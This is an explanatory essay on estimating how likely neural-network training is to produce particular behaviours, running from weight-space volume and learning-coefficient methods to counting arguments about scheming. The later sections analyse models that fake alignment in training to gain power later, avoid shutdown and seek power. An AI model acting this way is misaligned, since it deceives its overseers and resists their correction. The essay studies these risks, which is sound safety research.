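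The volume estimate is unbiased in theory, but only because an extremely rare sample would be large enough to make up for all the others. In practice the estimate is almost always too low. It is almost never far too high, because an unbiased estimator of a positive quantity has at most a 10^−m chance of overestimating it by a factor of 10^m, so the estimate is a confident lower bound on the volume. When two ways of choosing directions disagree, the larger estimate is better, but nobody knows how far even that is from the true volume.

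For Pythia 31M, a small language model from the family that van der Wal and colleagues retrained, the estimated probability is about 10^−360,000,000. That corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter. Scherlis and Belrose interpret this kind of number as the network's information content. But a computer stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so a plain copy of the weights would be a shorter description. Either the estimated probability is far too low, or training has moved the weights to values that the initial distribution makes very improbable, or both.

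The choice of limit has a relatively small effect on the exponent of the volume. On Pythia 31M, the volume grew roughly as the limit raised to the power d/2, so a limit ten times looser would add about 15 million to the exponent of −360 million.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a network that generalises well with one that generalises badly. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and then a "poisoned" version whose loss included an extra term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images. The poisoned network ended with the smaller estimated volume, with or without importance sampling. This held even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until around 30,000 steps, when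 its losses on the poison set and on ordinary test images diverged.

This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it's a limited test. Both figures are lower bounds, and how far each falls below the true value is unknown, so their order could be wrong, although the agreement between the two ways of choosing directions makes that less likely. The two networks were also trained with different losses. The comparison shows that a network that generalises badly can occupy less volume, but not that ordinary training avoids such networks for that reason.

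### How volume shrinks with the loss tolerance

Singular learning theory studies how the volume around a solution changes as the tolerance tightens. Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learning with models in which many parameter settings give the same function, where classical statistics breaks down. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that of the trained network. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, for small ε

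V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The logarithmic factor is a smaller correction, and c is a constant. Three examples with two weights show what λ measures, if u and v are the distances of the weights from their trained values:

| Rise in loss | λ | Volume left when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/100 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/10 |
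| (u + v)⁴ | 1/4 | about 1/3 |

In the second row, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so only one direction is constrained. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing. With d parameters, λ is therefore at most d/2.

For a Bayesian learner, λ acts as a penalty for complexity. After N training examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution with average loss L is roughly proportional to e^(−N·L − λ·log N). Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but a λ 50 higher. Ignoring smaller terms, the simple solution is more probable until N reaches about 670,000, after which the accurate one is. The posterior can therefore switch from one behaviour to another as data accumulate,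 even if the architecture and the source of the data stay the same.

Researchers have confirmed this kind of prediction for Bayesian learning in small models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the relation between Bayesian learning and training with SGD as conjectural, even for systems where training proceeds in visible stages. To apply the theory to networks trained with SGD, researchers treat the region around the current weights as a small Bayesian model, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the local Bayesian model. Researchers can use this model to describe the trained network, but it doesn't explain why training produced that network.

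### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact formulas for λ exist only for fairly simple classes of model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for cases that an earlier formula misses. For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start from the trained weights and run Langevin dynamics with an extra pull of strength γ back towards the starting point. The estimate is

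λ̂ = Nβ · (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the trained network),

where Nβ is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The formula works because, at a given temperature, random noise raises the average loss by the same amount in every direction where the loss is a parabola. Steep directions allow small movements and shallow ones allow large movements, and both raise the loss by 1/(2Nβ). Multiplying by Nβ gives 1/2 per constrained direction.

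With the pull, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · Nβμ/(Nβμ + γ) to this count, so directions with curvature well below γ/(Nβ) add almost nothing. A stronger pull keeps the sampler closer to the trained network but makes more of the constrained directions negligible in the count.

Researchers can check the sampler on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and have known learning coefficients. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on such networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, as Adam does in training, gave the best estimates.

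Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 graphics processor, a negligible amount of compute compared with training. They compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model by rounding its weights. The number of distinct weight values needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5 grew linearly with the estimated λ over a large range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98. But both quantities also rise during training, so part of the agreement may reflect how long the model had been trained.

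Urdshals and colleagues also point out that their estimates, which are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, look unrealistic. With Nβ = 30 and γ = 300, even perfect sampling would mostly miss directions with curvature well below 10. The sampler also ran for only 100 or 200 steps per chain, and the estimates depend on the temperature, which in theory should cancel out. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model at fixed settings and don't claim that the estimates are close to the true λ.

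The two ways of measuring volume give very different results. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrinks with an exponent of about d/2, or 15 million, while sampled learning coefficients for this family are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest the difference comes from their use of KL divergence instead of the loss, or from the Gaussian weighting, which limits the effect of flat directions. A network's outputs can change on many inputs while its average loss stays the same, so a limit on changes in behaviour constrains more directions than a limit on loss. The sampler's settings probably add to the difference.

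### Sampling near models with billions of parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss. The usual estimates at this scale therefore describe a region that includes networks with different behaviour.

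Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples in a region where predictions barely changed. They measured each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the layers between them) at 154 training checkpoints, on a task in which the model must close nested brackets. The loss in this region was almost exactly a parabola, so the estimate only counted directions with curvature above a threshold. The count didn't settle at a fixed value, and grew roughly 15-fold when they raised the inverse temperature 100-fold. The theory defines λ as a limit at ever finer tolerances, and these measurements were apparently still far from that limit.

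The estimates for the components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the damage from removing each one on the bracket task, but only 0.16 with brackets in natural text. The geometry around a network therefore contains some information about which parts matter for a behaviour, but so far the evidence comes mainly from one artificial task.

Sampling near a trained network can also help predict the effect of changing its training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked with a 9-billion-parameter reward model that preferred long, heavily formatted answers. They sampled weights around the trained model and recorded how its loss on each training example varied with its loss on benchmark questions. If the two losses tend to fall together, giving that example more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues reweighted the examples accordingly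 and trained again.

On questions where the correct answer had the plainer style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. On questions where the correct answer had the richer style, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. This trade was the target, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a local posterior can predict the direction in which SGD's results will move, but it gives no estimate of how probable the biased model was.

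### Local volume, total volume and the chance of training

To predict what training will produce, we need the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour. Getting there from local measurements takes two steps. The first is to go from the volume near one network to the total volume of networks with the behaviour. Networks within a neighbourhood with a limit of 0.01 nats behave almost identically, but a huge range of functions fit a description such as "relies on word overlap".

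A single function occupies many separate regions of weight space. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer with 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,568 orderings, and random initialisation is equally likely to land near the weights for any of them. Other networks may compute the same function in an entirely different way. Measuring the volume near one network gives no information about how many others compute the same function.

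The second step is from total volume to the chance of training. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two with an identity. For two behaviours A and B,

P_SGD(A)/P_SGD(B) = (volume of A/volume of B) × (density on A/density on B).

Here "volume" means probability under random initialisation, and "density" means the average factor by which training has multiplied that probability. In the perceptron with one training example, OR has twice the volume of "copy x1". Indefinite training doubles the probability of OR and quadruples that of "copy x1", so OR has half the density of "copy x1" and the two functions end up equally probable.

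In its strongest form, the volume hypothesis is that the density ratio is 1 for behaviours with the same training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. In a simple valley, gradient descent moves probability towards the bottom much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so it doesn't sample the valley in proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines which valley training ends up in, or at least that the volume ratio is usually further from 1 than the density ratio.

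The available methods estimate different parts of this:

| Method | What it estimates | Example of scale |
|---|---|---|
| distances along random directions | volume near one trained network (lower bound) | 31 million parameters |
| local learning coefficient | how fast the volume near one network shrinks | 6.9 billion parameters |
| guess and check | total volume of a behaviour among networks that fit | 32 training images |
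| Gaussian process | the same, for infinitely wide networks | 10,000 training images |
| repeated training | chance that SGD produces the behaviour | 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT |

Only repeated training estimates P_SGD directly. Volume estimates could replace repeated training if the density ratio were known to be close to 1, but they would have to be extremely precise. Telling whether one behaviour has 100 times the volume of another requires the error in the difference between the volumes' base-10 exponents to be well below 2. For Pythia 31M, a 1% error in the exponent is 3.6 million orders of magnitude.

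Scherlis and Belrose propose two improvements. The first is to estimate the volume by running Langevin sampling at a series of temperatures and combining the results. This would be much slower than their method but could show how accurate that method is. The second, which they leave to future work, is to measure the region of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would estimate P_SGD itself and test the volume hypothesis directly, but it requires knowing how small changes in the starting weights affect the finished network.

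### Calculating averages without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, studies a related problem in which the network is fixed and the inputs are random. Counting fails for the same reason as before. If a million random inputs cause no harmful output, the true rate could still be three in a million, which matters if a model handles billions of requests or if its users supply unusual inputs.

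*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared five ways to estimate these probabilities in small language models, using eight kinds of input, including English text, Spanish text and hexadecimal code. Two methods that search for inputs likely to cause the rare output had the lowest average errors. Both are forms of importance sampling, so they still depend on running chosen inputs through the network.

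A later ARC method avoids running inputs altogether. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a fully connected network's average output from its weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the distribution of neuron values from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The calculation has four steps:

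1. Start with Gaussian inputs, for which all cumulants above the second are zero.
2. At each weight matrix, update the cumulants. This step is exact for the cumulants tracked, because the operation is linear.
3. At each activation function, write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials and use the leading terms to approximate the new cumulants. Drop those above a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the average.

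The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/w^K for a network of width w, so the method works best in wide networks. Getting this rate requires treating a neuron's relation to itself more carefully than its relations to other neurons. Without that correction, the error stopped shrinking with width. For a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a strict enough accuracy target, the method provably needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

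On random ReLU networks of width 256, the most efficient versions had much lower error than ordinary sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times lower with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Counting operations somewhat overstates the method's efficiency, because minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

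The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeded a high threshold, with a budget equal to about 5,700 ordinary samples. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,700. Their method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried down to nearly one in 57 million.

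These averages are over inputs to one particular network, so ARC's method doesn't estimate how probable a behaviour is across training runs. It could show how often a trained network behaves in some way. Dunbar and Aaronson instead fixed the inputs and averaged over random weights.

So far the method has guarantees only for random weights. Wu and colleagues used its estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than SGD, perhaps because the weights stop being random once training begins. They suggest treating trained weights as a random part plus a structured part that training selected for low loss. They expect to need the training history as well as the final weights to identify the structured part.

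## Arguments about the goals that training will produce

Nobody can yet compute how likely training is to give a large model a particular goal, so people have argued from the number of possible goals. The best-known such argument is about scheming, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes as performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A scheming model scores very well on the proxy, but its score doesn't indicate what it will do once it can act freely.

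### Carlsmith's counting argument

A schemer must know that it is in training and understand how the training works, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It must also have a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Finally, performing well must help it gain power to pursue that goal, for example by preventing training from changing the goal.

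Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model that would get high reward. In his running example, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode:

| Kind of model | Example of its goal | Range of suitable goals |
|---|---|---|
| training saint | gold coins in this episode | very narrow |
| misgeneralised model | gold objects in this episode, if every gold object in training is a coin | narrow |
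| reward seeker | the reward itself in this episode | narrow |
| schemer | paperclips, staples or happiness over all time | very wide |

The argument then goes like this:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because high reward in training serves nearly all of them.
3. So more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
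4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It assumes that SGD is equally likely to produce any individual model that gets high reward. He notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so "more" has to refer to a measure, a rule for how much weight each region gets.

He doesn't accept the step from 3 to 4, because SGD might favour or disfavour schemers as a class. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which food he likes, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate, since he may prefer Mexican food.

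Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility that training produces a schemer deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why it wouldn't. He admits that this is unprincipled, but the number of goals still affects his judgment. He wouldn't give similar weight to the possibility that a model performs well in order to get its developers a pay rise.

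The hazy argument leaves open which distribution is right, and the candidates imply very different probabilities of scheming. If there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other suitable goal, scheming is practically certain under a uniform distribution over goals but 25% likely under a uniform distribution over the four kinds of model. Someone who thought these two distributions equally plausible would put the probability at about 62%.

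### Would the same reasoning predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that has only memorised its training data can do almost anything on new data. So there are "more" networks that memorise, and we should expect SGD to produce one.

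Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. Such networks generalise to new problems, but if every function that fits the training problems were equally probable, a network would get an unseen problem right only about once in 20,000 tries. Wider networks also usually generalise better, whereas the parody implies that bigger networks should generalise worse, since they can express more functions.

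Belrose and Pope use poisoned networks, like the one whose volume Scherlis and Belrose estimated, to show that badly generalising networks exist. Poisoned networks can fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data, and they are often close in parameter space to the good networks that SGD finds.

The parody refutes the assumption that training draws uniformly from the possible functions, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. It therefore also refutes the strict counting argument if "models" means functions. Belrose and Pope go much further and put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, so an estimate this low needs evidence that SGD disfavours schemers.

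They give two brief arguments against expecting scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when a subtle cue shows that it could escape. Both arguments have some force for a network that answers in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning first can carry out much longer chains, though its developers can then read them. Training also overcomes the initial bias towards smooth functions wherever the data require sharp distinctions.

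Networks' success at generalising is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is mostly success on new data from the same source as the training data. The hundred copies of BERT all did well on new sentence pairs like those they were trained on, but almost all of them misjudged the same type of passive sentence. They had learned something regular that the designers didn't intend. Neither a uniform distribution over functions nor the assumption that networks generalise as people want would have predicted this.

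### Goals as causes or as descriptions

Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count. Under the principle of indifference, we give every outcome the same probability when we know of no reason to favour one, so the results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a probability of 50%.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. That would justify counting goals but not behaviours, provided a model has a separate "goal slot" whose contents drive everything it does. Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD builds such a slot, because a network trained as a whole for one task usually does better than one assembled from reusable parts. They think a trained model has many habits that depend on context, and that a "goal" is our summary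 of them.

They add that even an explicit internal objective needn't describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital planning system samples N operation plans from a language model and uses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large N, they expect the system to find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but not a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators. This is best-of-n sampling, so the outcome depends on the language model's distribution over plans as well as on the classifier. A language model that often generated blackmail plans could give a different result.

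If goals are only descriptions of behaviour, counting goals is no better evidence of what training will produce than counting functions. But developers would still have to ask how a model behaves in situations that training didn't cover.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who had himself made counting arguments for deceptive models, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He said a sound argument must count the programs or parameter settings that compute a function, and that his own arguments had always done so.

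He illustrated this with points that lie on a straight line. A learner could fit the line, or memorise each point and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. Many programs compute the same line, because one can take the shortest and add any number of comments or other unused bits. It can therefore seem, wrongly, that there is only one way to fit the line and a vast number of ways to memorise the points.

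The arithmetic is easy if we treat a model as a program of exactly L bits, with every string of L bits equally probable:

1. If the line takes 100 bits to specify, the other L − 100 bits are free, so 2^(L−100) strings compute it.
2. Suppose memorising the points takes 10,000 bits, and a particular set of arbitrary answers elsewhere takes another m bits. Then 2^(L−10,000−m) strings compute that function.
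3. There are 2^m such sets of answers, so memorising functions have 2^(L−10,000) strings in total.
4. The line is therefore 2^9,900 times as probable as all the memorising functions together.

The number of arbitrary answers, 2^m, has cancelled out, and the same thing happens with goals. Suppose it takes h bits to pick out the intended goal from everything the model knows about, and d bits to add the reasoning by which a schemer decides to perform well. Schemers can have any of 2^g goals, but each goal takes g bits to specify, so g cancels and the ratio of schemers to training saints is 2^(h − d). Schemers have an advantage only if the extra reasoning takes fewer bits than picking out the intended goal.

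This helps explain a more recent exchange in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, posted after GPT-5's release in August 2025. One commenter argued that counting and simplicity are two aspects of the same thing, because "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Another asked what counting still adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. In the calculation above, counting adds nothing beyond the difference between h and d.

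The disagreement is mainly about the size of d. The first commenter thought that anyone who asks about powerful AI has already assumed that the model can plan and deceive, so the extra reasoning needs little further specification. That is reasonable for the ability to plan, but the model must also use that ability during training to pursue a distant goal, and nobody has measured how much further specification that requires.

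Carlsmith gives a rough estimate of h. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, an efficient code can point to an average one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion, so he doubts that saving them matters much. The saving would matter if training sampled parameter settings in proportion to their volume and each extra bit halved that volume, because 50 bits would then change the probability by a factor of about 10^15.

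All of this assumes that a program's length determines its probability, which isn't true of real networks. A very short program can copy a string of bits, but only a tiny share of a plain network's parameter space implements copying. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs by length, is wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning, and he prefers the most realistic prior that one can still reason about. When his critics suggested the Gaussian process that wide networks approach, he agreed that it was the right kind of distribution but said that it is hard to connect to something like deception. Nobody in that discussion produced a calculation connecting the two.

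Measurements can't yet fill the gap, because existing volume estimates are far too imprecise to detect a factor of 10^15. Even exact volumes would give the posterior, not the distribution of networks that SGD produces.

### Uncertainty about what SGD favours

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails in the same way as the strict one. There also seem to be many ways for a model to overfit and still perform well in training, so by the same reasoning overfitting would deserve substantial weight.

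Perhaps someone who had never seen a neural network generalise should give overfitting some weight by the same reasoning. The hazy argument gives scheming weight only if there is no further reason to doubt it. Decades of experiments have provided such a reason for overfitting but not for scheming, because a schemer could pass the same tests of generalisation. The hazy argument can therefore still hold as a statement of ignorance, despite the parody. But it can't support a particular probability, and it should lose weight as people learn more about SGD.

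Carlsmith himself suggests how a bias in SGD could outweigh a very large number of schemer goals. Suppose again that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other suitable goal. If each gradient step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the schemers' advantage in numbers, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But a step can only do this if schemers and other models get different rewards, which they won't if they behave identically throughout training.

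For a Bayesian learner, a difference in loss counts once for every training example, so a small difference can cancel a factor of 2^100, or about e^69. Over a trillion tokens of text, a schemer's loss would need to be only 7 × 10^−11 higher per token. Over 100,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, it would need to be about 0.0007 higher per episode. Very small disadvantages could therefore determine whether training produces a schemer, if SGD is sensitive to them.

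Carlsmith expects scheming to require extra computation, because a schemer has to work out that it should perform well and keep checking whether it is time to stop. He imagines a model that can run fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If the decision to perform well takes ten of them, it uses at least 0.1% of the available computation. By a similarly rough estimate, representing a complex goal such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

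The comparison is suggestive at best, since equal shares of computation and parameters needn't affect reward equally. Carlsmith also points out that a model with some form of memory might not have to repeat the decision for every input. Overall, he estimates that a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than humans and trained by standard methods has about a 25% chance of being a schemer.

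### Bertrand's paradox

A classic puzzle in probability shows why a count needs a stated distribution. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
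|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them. | With one point at a corner of the triangle, the other lies on the arc between the other two corners. | 1/3 |
| Pick a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord through that point at right angles. | The point lies in the half of the radius nearest the centre. | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. | The point lies inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. | 1/4 |

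Each of the three methods is uniform over something, but they give different probabilities because "random chord" doesn't specify a procedure. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of 22 May 2026, applies this point to arguments that most possible goals for a superintelligent system are incompatible with human survival. Treating an AI system as a random draw from a space of goals requires projecting a complicated mind onto a simpler space, and the proportions depend on the projection, just as Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map.

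Even the perceptron with two weights has this problem. Three functions fit its single training example, and two of them output 1 on the input (1,1). If all three are equally probable, a "random fitting network" outputs 1 there with probability 2/3. The probability is 3/4 under the posterior and either 5/8 or 1 under SGD, depending on when training stops.

A commenter on the post objected that the choice of distribution hardly matters in practice, because almost any distribution assigns a tiny probability to minds that value human happiness unless someone builds human values into it. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and has the same weakness, because "almost any distribution" only has a meaning if we have a measure over distributions.

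The commenter then proposed considering every possible setting of an immense transformer's weights. Some fraction of the settings would be superintelligent, the commenter argued, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The author thought this a more reasonable starting point, but compared it to considering every DNA sequence that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Most of those organisms would be masses of brain tissue and hardly any would have legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that produces friendliness as reliably as evolution produces legs.

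The transformer example does specify a distribution, but it draws networks at random and keeps those that happen to be superintelligent. Training instead keeps changing a network until it fits a particular set of data. When the data are human text and human judgements of the answers, this can change the proportions enormously. The commenter largely accepted this. In numbers made up for illustration, the commenter gave a random superintelligent network about a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly and a fully trained one perhaps 50%. The final estimate then comes almost entirely from beliefs about training rather than from the count. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but said they provide less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

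Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* makes a harsher comparison, to creationist arguments about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, point out that almost none of them work, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen by chance, but they leave out selection. The comparison is fair to a bare claim that most goals are bad, but less fair to Carlsmith, who counts only models that have already passed selection for high reward and asks which of them training would produce.

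The paradox doesn't show that probabilities for trained networks are meaningless. A training recipe specifies how to draw the starting weights and how to update them, so the SGD distribution is as definite as the distribution produced by any one of the three ways to draw a chord.

### Goals that fit the training rewards

Some counting arguments are theorems. Alexander Turner and others proved that, in many environments, most reward functions give an agent a reason to seek power, for example by avoiding shutdown. One objection is that training doesn't pick a goal at random from all reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond by counting only goals that are compatible with training. These are the reward functions under which the agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. They assume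 that the agent learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely.

They then put the agent in a new state, from which it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that gives its reward once. Carrying on leads to other states that training never visited, some of which the agent can return to again and again. The proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Training never reached any of these states, so we can exchange their rewards without changing what the agent does in training. The new reward function is still in the set.
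2. Take a goal for which shutting down is best. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state to which the agent can return often enough.
3. Exchange the rewards of the shutdown state and one such state. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by carrying on, so shutting down is no longer best.
4. If n states allow this exchange, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favour carrying on.
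5. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

With 9 such states the share is at least 90%, and with 99 it is at least 99%. A state counts if the agent can expect more than one visit to it after discounting, which makes later rewards worth less. Suppose the agent needs 30 moves to reach a state where it can stay. If each move reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the visits are worth about 0.5 in total, so the state doesn't count. If each move reduces it by 1%, they are worth about 75, so the state counts. An agent that cares more about the distant future therefore has more ways to gain from avoiding shutdown.

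An agent of this kind doesn't have to deceive anyone in training. It does what its goal requires in familiar states, and problems arise when it reaches a state where the training rewards no longer constrain its goal.

The assumption of equal probability is again the weak point. The proof needs only part of it, namely that rearranging the rewards of unseen states doesn't change a goal's probability. Under that assumption, the reward an agent learns to attach to an unseen state doesn't depend on what the state is like. Networks don't extrapolate this way, since they tend to treat similar inputs alike. In CoinRun, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both compatible with training, and the agents consistently behaved as if they had learned the second. If a training recipe gave half of its probability to goals that accept shutdown and spread the rest uniformly, the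 share that avoids shutdown would be about half, even with 99 such states.

Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The assumption about negative rewards matters because if every reward were negative, shutting down would limit the agent to a single penalty, and so would be the best choice under most goals. In training episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, so we can't determine from the training data which case applies.

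Compatibility with training therefore doesn't by itself make power-seeking rare. Their theorem predicts that if training leaves the values of unseen states effectively random, an agent that learns a goal will probably avoid shutdown. The theorem assumes this randomness, but whether training produces it depends on the inductive bias.

### Goals that form early and stay

All of these counts concern finished models. A different group of arguments depends on the order in which a model acquires its properties. Mark Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, starts from a counting argument similar to Carlsmith's, but then asks how much each gradient step gains from moving a model in different directions:

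1. Early in training the model has a proxy goal that differs a lot from what training rewards, so correcting the goal brings large gains.
2. Once the proxy goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% provide any pressure to correct it, and progress becomes slow.
3. Learning more about the world keeps improving performance. For a model that predicts text, this includes learning how training works, since some of the text is about that.
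4. When the model understands its training well enough, it can get full reward for the sake of its own goal. The pressure to correct that goal then disappears.

Xu adds a toy timeline in which the model becomes able to deceive at step 125, long before its goal is reliably correct. The timeline shows that this order is possible but doesn't show that it is likely, because Xu chose the growth curves.

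A critic in the comments pointed out that the model needs long-term goals before any of this can start. If training rewards only short-term results, caring about the distant future brings no benefit until the model is already a schemer. Xu answers this kind of objection by saying that "get apples" may be a simpler goal to learn than "get apples in this episode". Xu also considers adversarial training, in which developers keep finding cases where the proxy and the goal diverge. If a model has learned to take round red things off trees when it should pick apples, they can show it red ornaments and light bulbs. Xu thinks this helps a deceptive model as much as an honest one, since both learn what the trainers want. The critic replied that the model would meet such examples before it was capable of deception, when the examples could still correct its goal.

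Carlsmith takes seriously a similar story, in which a model develops an ambitious long-term goal because that goal happens to correlate with good performance. When the model later becomes situationally aware, the goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. He considers the first step one of the weaker parts of the story. Developers can train against such goals before the model becomes situationally aware, but they may not think of all the relevant cases or notice when it has become aware. A model that has learned to predict huge amounts of text may be close to situational awareness before any such training begins.

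In another version, the model becomes situationally aware while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward, and SGD then changes that goal to the nearest one that earns the maximum. Because schemer goals are so common, one of them may well be nearest. If Bob has 100 Chinese restaurants and 10 Mexican ones scattered at random around his house, the nearest is Chinese with probability 91%. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, their number hardly matters. Schemer goals may be clustered like this, since a model with short-term goals would have to extend its time horizon to reach any of them. SGD also moves in small steps, and it is unclear whether a slightly longer horizon would raise the reward before the model has become a full schemer.

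An early goal might not stay in place. Once a model performs well for instrumental reasons, its behaviour in training no longer depends on which goal it has, so small pressures such as a penalty on large weights might move the model from one schemer goal to another. In the two-weight perceptron, though, the weight that didn't affect the error never changed.

A distribution that depends only on the final fit, such as the Bayesian posterior for a training set S, ignores the order of the examples and whether SGD could reach a given network by small improvements. Suppose that 90% of training runs acquire a schemer goal early and keep it, and 10% acquire the intended goal. Suppose also that, among networks that fit all the data, those with the intended goal have 1,000 times the volume of those with a schemer goal. The posterior probability of a schemer is then about 0.1%, while the probability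 under SGD is 90%. If developers moved the adversarial examples to the start of training, the SGD probability could fall sharply without any change in the posterior.

How often training works like this is an empirical question. Carlsmith treats the close match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling as weak evidence that the path doesn't matter much. He also warns against reading too much into differences between seeds. The hundred copies of BERT varied widely on some unfamiliar sentences, but a hundred independent draws from a posterior would vary too, so variation alone doesn't show that the order of learning matters. Uniform outcomes wouldn't show that the order is irrelevant, since every run could go through the same stages and get stuck in the same place.

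A more direct test would change only the order of the training data while holding the final fit fixed. The experiments with repeated pretraining come close. Models with different seeds but practically identical pretraining loss generalised very differently after the same fine-tuning, though these models were small and had no long-term goals.

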